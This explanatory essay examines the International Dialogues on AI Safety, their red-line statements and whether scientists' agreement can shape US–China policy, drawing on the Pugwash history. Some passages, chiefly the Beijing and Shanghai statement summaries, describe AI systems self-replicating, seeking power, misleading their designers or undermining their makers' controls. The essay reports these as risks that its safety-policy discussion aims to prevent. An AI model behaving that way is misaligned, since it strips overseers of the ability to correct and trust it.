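# The International Dialogues on AI Safety: the Pugwash model and whether scientists' agreement can shape US–China AI policy

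## What the dialogues are and how they are meant to influence governments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings where senior scientists from China and Western countries discuss the most extreme risks of artificial intelligence and then sign a public statement of what they agree on. The first took place in October 2023 and the fifth in 2026. The scientists worry that people may misuse AI, for instance to design weapons of mass destruction, or lose control of it and be unable to correct or stop it. The participants speak for themselves, but the organisers hope that what they agree will reach governments, above all those of the United States and China. Both countries are among the leaders in building powerful AI, but Guest, Aird and Heide argued in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise by default because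 relations between the two are so strained.

People around the dialogues cite the Pugwash conferences as the precedent. Scientists from both Cold War blocs met at these conferences from 1957 onwards to discuss nuclear weapons and arms control. Gardels opened an account of the third dialogue, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, with the 1955 manifesto of Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, which led to Pugwash. The scientists at the second dialogue wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that coordination among scientists and governments had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe.

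### Unofficial diplomacy

Track I diplomacy means official talks between governments. One example, described in Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, is the intergovernmental AI dialogue that China's foreign ministry announced after President Trump's summit visit to Beijing. In Track II diplomacy, people from rival countries meet unofficially. They may have close professional contacts in government, as long as everyone in the room understands that they speak for themselves. Track 1.5 is a hybrid in which officials attend unofficially alongside outside experts.

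IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, though not all its signatories are outside government. A senior executive of Singapore's government agency for information technology and media signed the third statement, for example. The line between scientist and state is even less clear on the Chinese side. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in such meetings to have closer government connections than American ones, and pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a quasi-government organisation that receives money from the central government and the city of Beijing and also develops frontier models. BAAI later co-hosted the second dialogue, and both its chairman and its director signed the statement. Scientists that close to the state can reach officials more easily, but they may be less free to speak, and foreign listeners have reason to wonder whose opinion they are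 hearing.

Two more terms come from the study of how experts and non-profits influence policy. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share an understanding of a problem and advise governments on it. Guest and colleagues believe such networks helped bring about nuclear arms control, and hoped dialogues on AI safety would work the same way. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity should produce its intended effect. Writing out the chain makes it possible to check whether each step happens.

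### The conveners, the Safe AI Forum and the five meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner and later a Nobel laureate, joined at the second meeting.

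Some signatories also come from industry. According to IDAIS, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the second statement, and a researcher at the American company Anthropic signed the third.

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) runs the meetings. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, worked with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, to help develop the first dialogue. SAIF began in 2023 as a project within FAR.AI's legal and financial structure, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced on 1 May 2025 that SAIF had completed its move to an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs.

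| Meeting | Date | Place | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Registration and independent audits of the most capable models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| IDAIS-Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| IDAIS-Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Emergency preparedness, proof of safety before deployment, research on verification |
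| IDAIS-Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| IDAIS-London | 2026 (reported 3 June) | London | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Oxford signatories released their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. It already included the idea of red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no system should have. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) carries the full statement, under which a system that crossed a red line would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. The signatories did not specify what the lines were.

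Five months later, the Beijing signatories proposed five red lines. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. Nor should any system consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. The signatories wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's rules meet a common standard.

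The Venice meeting focused on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for developers to submit a safety case before deploying any model above a set level of capability. A safety case is a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. National safety authorities would register models, report incidents to each other and agree on contingency plans. The statement also asks states to keep safety separate from their wider competition over AI, so that academics and engineers could continue to cooperate on it.

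The Shanghai text repeated much of this. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter noted that earlier statements had placed the dangers mostly in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. Concordia AI is a safety organisation whose chief executive signed the text.

In London the emphasis moved again, to misuse by third parties. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that non-state actors with little technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse will follow soon after. The declaration still included loss of control, as one of the larger challenges that the cyber threat should be taken as a warning of.

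### From a meeting to a policy

The organisers of the first dialogue gave three aims in their press release: to build a shared understanding of the risks, to inform intergovernmental processes, and to lay foundations for further cooperation. The report by Guest and colleagues, which has the same date as the Oxford statement, gives the clearest account of how dialogues might achieve such aims. Heide, one of SAIF's founders, co-wrote the report and signed the statement. The report covers safety dialogues in general, and its three authors admit to limited experience of them, so it is better evidence of Heide's thinking than of any settled SAIF doctrine. Together, the press release and the report suggest a chain of six steps.

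1. **Scientists meet and come to trust each other.** Guest and colleagues state this outright. Trust should make for franker discussion, and should help participants to coordinate afterwards when they try to get safety measures adopted at home.
2. **They agree on the risks.** Both documents state this. Guest and colleagues thought that a narrow subject and a mostly technical guest list would help, because technical questions more often have answers that people can work towards together.
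3. **They publish.** This has been the practice at all five meetings, although the 2023 report only advised organisers to consider it.
4. **Each government learns that experts on both sides are worried.** This is partly stated. Guest and colleagues wrote that a published text could create common knowledge of the experts' concern, meaning that everyone knows of it and knows that the others know. That governments in particular take notice, and believe what they read, is an inference.
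5. **Advisers carry the ideas inward.** Guest and colleagues expected much of the influence to come from participants talking privately with the organisations they belong to. Those may be universities or companies, so the last stretch, from there to a ministry, is again inferred. IDAIS has shortened it by having scientists present their statements to officials or policymakers in person.
6. **Official talks begin from shared terms.** The report calls dialogues a possible "stepping stone" to deeper cooperation, through trust and through agreement on which measures are worth having. The shared vocabulary is mostly inference. It has some basis in the report's advice to compile bilingual glossaries, since safety terms can carry different nuances in English and Chinese (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security"). IDAIS publishes its statements in both languages.

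The steps need not happen in this order. A participant can brief a ministry without any public statement, and Guest and colleagues expected such private contact to matter a great deal. This makes the theory hard to test, because private briefings should leave little trace, and the public statements, which are easier to trace, may have less influence.

The dialogues could also influence policy without any cooperation between governments. Guest and colleagues list greater concern and understanding as a benefit in its own right, since a government that listens to its own worried scientists might tighten its rules whatever its rival does. New safety rules in one country would therefore be weak evidence that the dialogues lead to international cooperation.

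The international half depends on a jump between steps 4 and 6. A joint statement is direct evidence of what scientists think, but a government deciding whether to hold back wants to know what the other government will do.

### An illustration with two countries

The numbers here are invented and only illustrate what a joint statement could and could not change. Two countries each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other is in the same position.

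| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **This country races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, but restraining alone is the worst outcome for either, so a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it believes the rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two thirds.

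If a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other side will show restraint, it will race, because it expects a payoff of 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. If its estimate rises to 70 per cent, it will choose restraint, because it now expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, even though neither the technology nor its own preferences have changed. Guest and colleagues had this situation in mind when they wrote that a published text might stop American and Chinese actors from both neglecting safety measures in the belief that the other side would not reciprocate.

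The example also shows why publishing might add something to private advice. Each government could hear from its own scientists that racing is dangerous, accept it, and race anyway, because it does not know that the other has heard and accepted the same thing. A public statement signed by scientists from both countries addresses that problem directly. How much it changes *p* depends on how much influence the rival's scientists seem to have over their own government, and if they seem to have very little, *p* barely changes.

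If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects a lasting economic or military lead, racing is worth 3*p* + 2 on average. Even a country that is certain its rival will restrain itself gets 4 by doing the same and 5 by racing, so no belief about the rival is enough to make restraint the better choice. In this case, the scientists first have to persuade governments that the winner of a race would also be harmed.

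If *w* is the payoff from racing alone, a country restrains itself when *w* is below 4 and *p* is above 2/(6 − *w*). The required *p* is two thirds at *w* = 3, as before, and 40 per cent at *w* = 1. Warnings about loss of control, if governments believe them, lower *w*. This can make trust helpful where it was previously useless, and further reductions in *w* lower the amount of trust required. The London statement arguably makes the same case in terms that security officials already know, since a criminal group with state-level hacking tools could also attack the country that won the race. But a government that hears mainly how powerful AI will be may raise its estimate of *w*, a risk that Guest and colleagues recognised.

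### What the Safe AI Forum works on now

SAIF has since moved some of its effort from statements to procedures. *Safe AI Forum*, a project description from the research training programme MATS, lists joint testing, incident handling, and technical tools, including verification, that could support credible international commitments. Saad Siddiqui, a SAIF researcher, also co-led *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which examines where rivals might be able to do such work together.

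Joint testing is meant to address the vagueness of the red lines. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are fine in a declaration, but laboratories in Shanghai and London could apply them to the same model and reach different conclusions. SAIF's project is to compare risk thresholds, test methods and reporting formats, so that Chinese and Western institutions could align their tests or accept each other's results. Yawen Duan, who works on the project, previously led the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of the 2025 dialogue.

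The work on incidents covers shared reporting categories, communication channels, joint investigations and crisis protocols. In the illustration, this work keeps *p* from falling once it is high enough. A rival could take a serious accident as proof that the other country was secretly racing, and would then stop restraining itself.

Verification changes the theory more than either of these, because it can make restraint the better choice even where racing alone yields 5. Suppose both countries have agreed to restrain and one considers cheating. The other detects this with probability *q* and responds by racing too. The cheating country gets 2 if caught and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 3*q*. If *q* is above one third, this is less than the 4 it would get by keeping the agreement. Fairly poor detection would therefore be enough, provided that the response comes before the cheating country has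 built up a decisive lead, which is a demanding condition when the technology moves fast.

This work also brings SAIF into contact with experts at Chinese AI policy and safety bodies. When a delegation visited Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance on 6 March 2026, visiting researchers from SAIF presented designs for international agreements and ways to check compliance with them (I-AIIG, 2026). Experts from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, attended. So did experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which, according to Concordia AI, has an important role in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. Staff at such bodies are less eminent than Turing Award winners, but they are among the people likely to have to work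 out how to test a model or report an accident if official talks ever reach those questions.

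## What the history of Pugwash shows

Gardels, a supporter of the dialogues, holds that the Pugwash conferences, their model, influenced the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He believes AI scientists could have similar influence because they are disinterested and know the technology firsthand. Pugwash still exists, and its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, drew a parallel between AI and the dawn of the nuclear age at a conference near Rome in July 2026, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

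Historians find the record harder to interpret. Two episodes, one about monitoring a test ban and one about missile defence, best show how far the scientists' ideas spread and where they stalled.

### Scientists with unequal access to power

Eleven scientists signed the 1955 manifesto, and only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how a small committee then built an organisation around these meetings. It chose whom to invite, insisted that participants not tell outsiders who had said what, and hoped they would quietly pass ideas to people they knew in government. IDAIS relies much more on signed public statements.

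The participants had very different relationships with their governments. Soviet bloc and Chinese authorities chose delegates they considered politically reliable, briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned. Leading Soviet members had direct links to the Kremlin. Western participants could criticise their own governments freely but had trouble getting a hearing, and American officials suspected some of them of being communist dupes. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength", in which scientists in a centralised dictatorship have less freedom to dissent but more direct access to decision-makers.

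Pugwash's funding made the suspicion worse. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the first conference and hosted it at his country lodge. He was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave American anti-communists a reason to attack the scientists he supported. The American group eventually broke with him and struggled to replace his money. The historian Paul Rubinson (2019) studied these difficulties in *Pugwash literature review*, and *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* includes some of his figures. The American group estimated that it needed $50,000 in 1963, and in most years it got by on about half that.

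After a 1960 meeting in Moscow, Washington and London began to see the Pugwash conferences as useful, and people close to power started to attend, including Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser. But officials preferred contacts they could disown. In 1967 the Johnson administration let Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, pass messages to North Vietnam through two Frenchmen, one of them a Pugwash scientist. The exchange remained unofficial and ended that autumn without peace talks.

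### The sealed seismic stations

Negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. Underground testing was the obstacle, because distant instruments could detect a tremor but couldn't always show whether an earthquake or a bomb had caused it. The United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites, so that it could tell the difference, but Soviet leaders saw inspections as a cover for spying. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20, and the Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961.

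In September 1962, at a Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of sealed, unmanned stations, or "black boxes", that would record data automatically. An international authority would collect and analyse the records. The scientists argued that with enough good data, the authority would need to request very few inspections. They were developing an existing idea. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1962), the United States had earlier suggested using unmanned stations to supplement staffed ones.

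Khrushchev raised the proposal almost at once, in a private message to Kennedy dated 28 September. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the suggestions were interesting but that he read them differently. He wanted many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned for the earthquake zones, and he still wanted inspectors. The scientists' phrase "very few" was loose enough for Moscow to treat the boxes as a near-substitute for inspection and for Washington to treat them as an aid to it.

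The number of inspections was partly a scientific question. The American position was one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such tremors a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections, while the Americans thought there might be 100, which meant 20. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, recalled telling the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments now allowed a figure of eight to ten. Dean considered two or three useless in practice, since the United States would always want to hold one back. Kuznetsov refused to tie the number of inspections to the count of tremors.

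The two men also remembered their discussion differently. When Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December, he believed that Dean had hinted at two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had never gone below eight.

Another mistake in Khrushchev's letter matters more for the Pugwash model. He described the black boxes as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal, that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves without consulting responsible officials, and that none of them was a seismologist. Dean distrusted the idea for the same reason. A joint statement by scientists is supposed to help each government judge the other's intentions, but this one misled the Soviet government about the American position.

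Khrushchev did accept inspections in principle again in that December letter, and the black boxes may have made a small number of them easier to defend at home. But the reason he gave was that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made a test ban possible. He offered three sites for automatic stations. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help detect tremors but do little to identify them. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, and American and Soviet officials, later joined by the British, met ten times that month to discuss the remaining details.

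The United States came down to seven inspections a year, according to Brac (1984) in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reports that in April 1963 the American and British ambassadors were believed to have offered a total of 30 over seven years, or just over four a year. The Soviet ceiling was three. The gap had narrowed from 17 inspections to little more than one, yet the two sides still failed to agree. Better seismology was unlikely to close a gap that small. Brac blames factions in both countries that resisted any compromise.

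The treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and allowing them to continue underground. Each country could watch for the banned explosions from outside its rival's territory, so the treaty needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. Kennedy had already proposed this partial ban in the message where he discussed the Pugwash idea, and as early as 1960 the United States had suggested banning atmospheric tests first.

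Pugwash may still have helped in ways that don't show in the text. People closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. But there were other private channels. Kraft and Sachse point to recent research on Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, not a scientist, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the month of the treaty.

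### Missile defence

The argument against missile defence is less intuitive than the argument against testing, so scientists had more to contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 missiles each and that each can shoot down 150. The defence is nearly worthless against a full attack, because 850 missiles get through. But a country that strikes first and destroys 800 missiles on the ground faces only 200 in reply, and its defence cuts those to 50. Missile defence therefore rewards whoever attacks first. A rival that understands this will build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner, which makes both countries less safe.

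American officials made a version of this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin rejected it, saying he thought offensive weapons were the problem and saw nothing wrong with weapons that protected people. Yet in 1972 his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each.

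*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the change to a group of American experts who worked out the theory of arms control at home. The American government adopted their ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty put them into practice. Adler saw Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people on both sides made and kept contact. In his account, the conferences mattered, but their success depended on one of the two governments having already accepted the idea.

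Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the stronger case for the scientists. American physicists brought the argument to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in 1964, three years before Glassboro. They kept making it over the following years, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of Pugwash. Some of the Soviet participants changed their minds and then used their standing at home to press the case. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani re-examined this account for funders of work on catastrophic risks. She found it fairly persuasive, but rated the evidence that Soviet scientists changed their government's position as only weakly positive.

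Soviet leaders might have had other reasons to accept limits on missile defence. Three months after Glassboro, the United States announced a missile defence system of its own, so Moscow faced an expensive race against a richer country. Rani thought it equally likely that the scientists' concerns played an important part in persuading Soviet leaders and that the leaders would have accepted limits anyway. In her view, the scientists gave them another reason for a policy they already leaned towards. Official negotiators still had to produce the treaty, with help from a private channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador.

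Missile defence is much better evidence for the theory behind IDAIS than the black boxes are. The black-box proposal reached both leaders within weeks, but neither changed his mind about what he needed. The case against missile defence took eight years to get from Udaipur to a treaty, but it probably did change some minds.

### What such histories cannot settle

Much of the evidence for influence comes from people with a reason to believe in it. Pugwash (1964) said in its newsletter that it had "little doubt" its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal for both superpowers to keep a small number of missiles while they disarmed. But when the Soviet foreign minister announced the proposal, the American physicist Bernard Feld, who later ran Pugwash, wrote that it sounded very much like an idea a great many Western arms controllers already supported. Soviet officials could have picked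 it up from any of them, according to this reading of Feld's letter, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted. Mikhail Gorbachev later told Joseph Rotblat, the Pugwash co-founder, that its scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. His account carries some weight because he made the decisions, but he was also complimenting Rotblat in person.

Archives are not much help in judging Pugwash's influence. Kraft and Sachse explain that its leaders did sensitive business in person or by telephone, partly because they worried about spies, and that governments still keep many nuclear records secret, so a missing document proves little either way. The two historians doubt that researchers should look for influence in the narrow sense, and treat Pugwash's survival as one sign that governments found it useful. They also call it "both a bridge and a battleground",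 since delegates never really put their national loyalties aside. They consider the belief that scientists can do so a myth, but one that Pugwash needed. Gardels's faith in disinterested scientists is close to this belief.

Other specialists take a middle view. Kubbig (1998) found evidence that the conferences mattered as a place to communicate, but also evidence of their limits. In *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) describe the impact on world politics as "modest". Their assessment carries some weight because Christiansen takes part in Pugwash.

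Even with better archives, the choice of Pugwash as the example would be a problem. People cite Pugwash because it is famous, and it is famous partly because they believe it succeeded. Suppose a successful dialogue is worth 100 units. The average dialogue is then worth 20 if one in five succeeds, but only 1 if one in a hundred does. The history of Pugwash is evidence of how much a success is worth, not of how often dialogues succeed. Rani accepts this but defends her choice, arguing that a few large successes may account for most of the value of unofficial diplomacy. That is a fair reason to study Pugwash, but it doesn't justify expecting the next dialogue to resemble it.

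### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, so scientists could reach the weapons' owners by persuading governments. Private companies build much of the most advanced AI and expect to profit from it. A state that agrees to restraint must therefore impose it on firms with a financial reason to resist, which considerably weakens the analogy. Private development also gives AI scientists a route that Pugwash never had, because some of them work for the developers and can argue for safety there directly.

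The evidence of danger also differs. By 1955 the public knew what had happened at Hiroshima and was already worried about fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Kennedy did not need scientists to tell him that nuclear war would be a catastrophe. Loss of control over AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about how likely it is. This seriously weakens the analogy with the test ban. Missile defence is a closer match, because nobody had seen a defensive system cause a war and the danger was still theoretical. If Evangelista is right, scientists persuaded a suspicious government to limit a technology that looked purely beneficial. The IDAIS scientists are attempting roughly the same thing.

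A second precedent for acting on an unproven danger comes from biology. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Although nobody had yet been harmed, the participants agreed on safety precautions that matched the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, and the American government followed with guidelines in 1976. But the scientists at Asilomar ran the laboratories that did this work and could largely regulate themselves, and no military rivalry hindered agreement. The academics who convened IDAIS have no such control over the companies that train the largest models.

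The nuclear comparison is weakest on checking compliance. The 1963 treaty covered only tests that outsiders could detect, and a ban on underground tests failed because of a dispute over a handful of inspections. Training an AI model produces no fallout or tremor, and a developer can copy the trained model in secret. The Venice signatories, whose text Gardels reproduces, hope that independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips will eventually make checking possible. The nuclear record suggests that an agreement should start with what rivals can already observe, even if that leaves out something important. It also suggests that better monitoring will not be enough if governments do not want an agreement.

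The Chinese participants' ties to their government support the analogy. Guest and colleagues liken these ties to those of Soviet scientists at Pugwash, and if Evangelista's paradox also holds in China, Chinese signatories may have more influence than Western ones. On the American side, Pugwash became more useful once people like Wiesner and Kissinger attended. The best-known Western scientists at IDAIS are university professors, and eminence alone gave the American physicists of the 1950s little influence.

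Pugwash's slow pace is a strong reason to doubt the comparison with IDAIS. Eight years passed between Russell's manifesto and the first treaty, and 15 between the first conference and the limits on missile defence. Pugwash may have had its greatest influence on Soviet policy only in the 1980s, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*. Missiles improved slowly enough that an argument from 1964 still applied in 1972. AI developers release more capable models several times a year, so a threshold that scientists agree on at one meeting may be out of date by the next. Still, it would be unfair to dismiss IDAIS for having no treaty to show after its first three years. Pugwash had none at that age either, and Western governments were only beginning to take an interest in it.

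## What experience of unofficial diplomacy says about running such meetings

Since Pugwash began, organisers have run hundreds of less famous unofficial dialogues, mostly between the two sides of a war or an ethnic dispute, and some have written down what they think works.

### Advice from other kinds of conflict

Guest and colleagues drew on two handbooks by experienced practitioners, Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) and *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* by Burgess and Burgess (2010). Both are mainly about ending violence, often between groups within one country, which limits how well their advice applies here. Burgess and Burgess explain that rivals rarely negotiate while they think they can win outright, and usually have to be stuck in a stalemate that hurts both. The United States and China are not in such a stalemate over AI. Burgess and Burgess also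 say that unofficial talks can help make a conflict ready for negotiation, which is closer to what IDAIS attempts.

The research behind such advice is thin. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review written for the United States Institute of Peace, calls some of the evidence "dubious". It describes its own guide to choosing a type of dialogue as tentative in places, and it covers only entrenched conflicts over identity.

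Guest and colleagues combined the handbooks with three past cases and their own judgement. They found the cases (Pugwash, Asilomar and a series of East–West workshops on AI ethics) through an unsystematic search, and they admit that none fits well. At Asilomar, for example, only 12 of the 139 participants they counted came from institutions in countries not allied with the United States. Their recommendations are sensible, but nobody has tested them on AI. Since Heide helped to write them, IDAIS's practice is not independent evidence for them.

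### Money, place and third countries

Guest and colleagues wanted funding to come from foundations with no strong link to a political party and no reputation as hawks or doves. Eaton's example had shown that the wrong donor could do harm. The known donors to IDAIS meet these criteria. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to SAIF totaling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* lists IDAIS among the dialogues that the charity and its members have funded.

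These donors have no obvious stake in the rivalry with China, but they are less neutral about AI. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so sceptics can object that the money comes from people who already believe in those risks.

Jones recommends meeting on neutral ground, where neither side seems to be in control. Guest and colleagues suggested Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has met in neither, alternating instead between China and countries allied with the United States. The latest meeting was at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

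Taking turns as host is a reasonable substitute for neutrality, and meeting in China has given the scientists access to officials. But a host can also gain publicity from its guests. During the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts attending the World AI Conference. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) carried a photograph of Chen with Hinton and Chen's remark that AI is a strategic priority for the city's development.

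Guests from third countries should make a meeting feel less like a contest between two powers, and less suspicious to outsiders, but suitable guests are hard to find. Besides the United States and China, the ten countries that publish the most AI research include only one, India, that Guest and colleagues did not count as a clear American ally. Inviting the best experts from elsewhere can therefore leave the Chinese side outnumbered. IDAIS has included people from Canada, Britain, Ireland and Singapore, but its lists for the first four meetings show no Indian institution.

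### Private talk and public signatures

Both handbooks favour joint problem-solving over bargaining. Participants first work out together what causes the dispute, then look for remedies. A facilitator can help by pointing out something neither side has noticed. Jones once worked with two groups that each believed their own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. The deadlock broke once he told them this. Small working groups can also help. Jones gives the example of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who were easier to bring together than the wider delegations because of their shared experience.

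Technical questions suit this approach, and IDAIS has given them time. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes a first day in Venice spent on topics such as early warning thresholds and verification, which became the basis of the statement. But people who must sign a text within three days have to agree on its wording, which probably brings back some of the bargaining.

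Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule because it lets people speak freely and stops a good proposal from becoming controversial because of who made it. IDAIS's published accounts report topics and conclusions without attributing remarks to anyone. Asilomar's organisers, by contrast, invited journalists. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought this had protected the scientists from looking like a secret committee imposing rules on everyone else.

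Guest and colleagues were undecided about whether to name participants at all. Anonymity protects people from attack at home and makes it easier for them to attend, but names give a statement its credibility and can raise the standing of those who sign. Their compromise was to name only the people who would benefit from publicity. IDAIS publishes a long list of signatories with each statement, which makes sense for a project that relies on their eminence. But anyone who could attend only in secret, which may well include officials with sensitive jobs, is unlikely to sign.

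### Whom to invite

Returning participants know the rules and trust each other more, while newcomers bring new contacts and expertise. IDAIS has mixed the two, and 21 of the 32 people on its list of Shanghai signatories had signed an earlier statement. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the law and governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two of the organisers, Heide and Gleave. Jones thinks facilitators should treat everyone fairly but need not hide their own views. Even so, when the organisers sign, the text looks less like an independent finding by the scientists they invited.

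The handbooks give conflicting advice on how sympathetic participants should be to the aims of the talks. Burgess and Burgess advise screening out people who have no interest in peace, because they disrupt the talks, but also note that nobody can change extremists' minds by talking only to moderates. IDAIS faces the same tension, which affects how much its statements count as evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks the case for taking loss of control seriously is equally likely to be strong or weak. A panel of scientists who were already worried might sign a warning 95 per cent of the time if the case were strong and 90 per cent if it were weak, so their signatures should raise the government's estimate that the case is strong from 50 per cent to about 51. A panel that included doubters might sign 80 per cent of the time if the case were strong and 20 per cent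 if it were weak, so its signatures should raise the estimate to 80 per cent. But the mixed panel would agree on a warning only half the time, and a public failure to agree should lower the estimate to 20 per cent.

IDAIS is closer to the worried panel. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had all warned publicly about extreme risks before they joined. Yann LeCun, a prominent doubter who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed none of the first four statements. A sceptical official in Washington learns little about the science from a statement by people who were already worried.

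The same official might learn more about China. Guest and colleagues suggested including people with hawkish as well as dovish views of the other countries, but even without that mix, an official can learn something when Chinese experts with government connections publicly sign a warning. How much depends on what the warning would require of China. In London, Yao and Zhang signed a call for testing before release, and for delays where necessary. The signatories thought delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so this request would burden them in a way that a general appeal for cooperation would not.

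### From the room to the ministry

Specialists call the movement of ideas from unofficial talks to official ones "transfer". Burgess and Burgess describe three routes: participants can spread ideas through their writing, teaching and organisations, advise negotiators, or become negotiators themselves.

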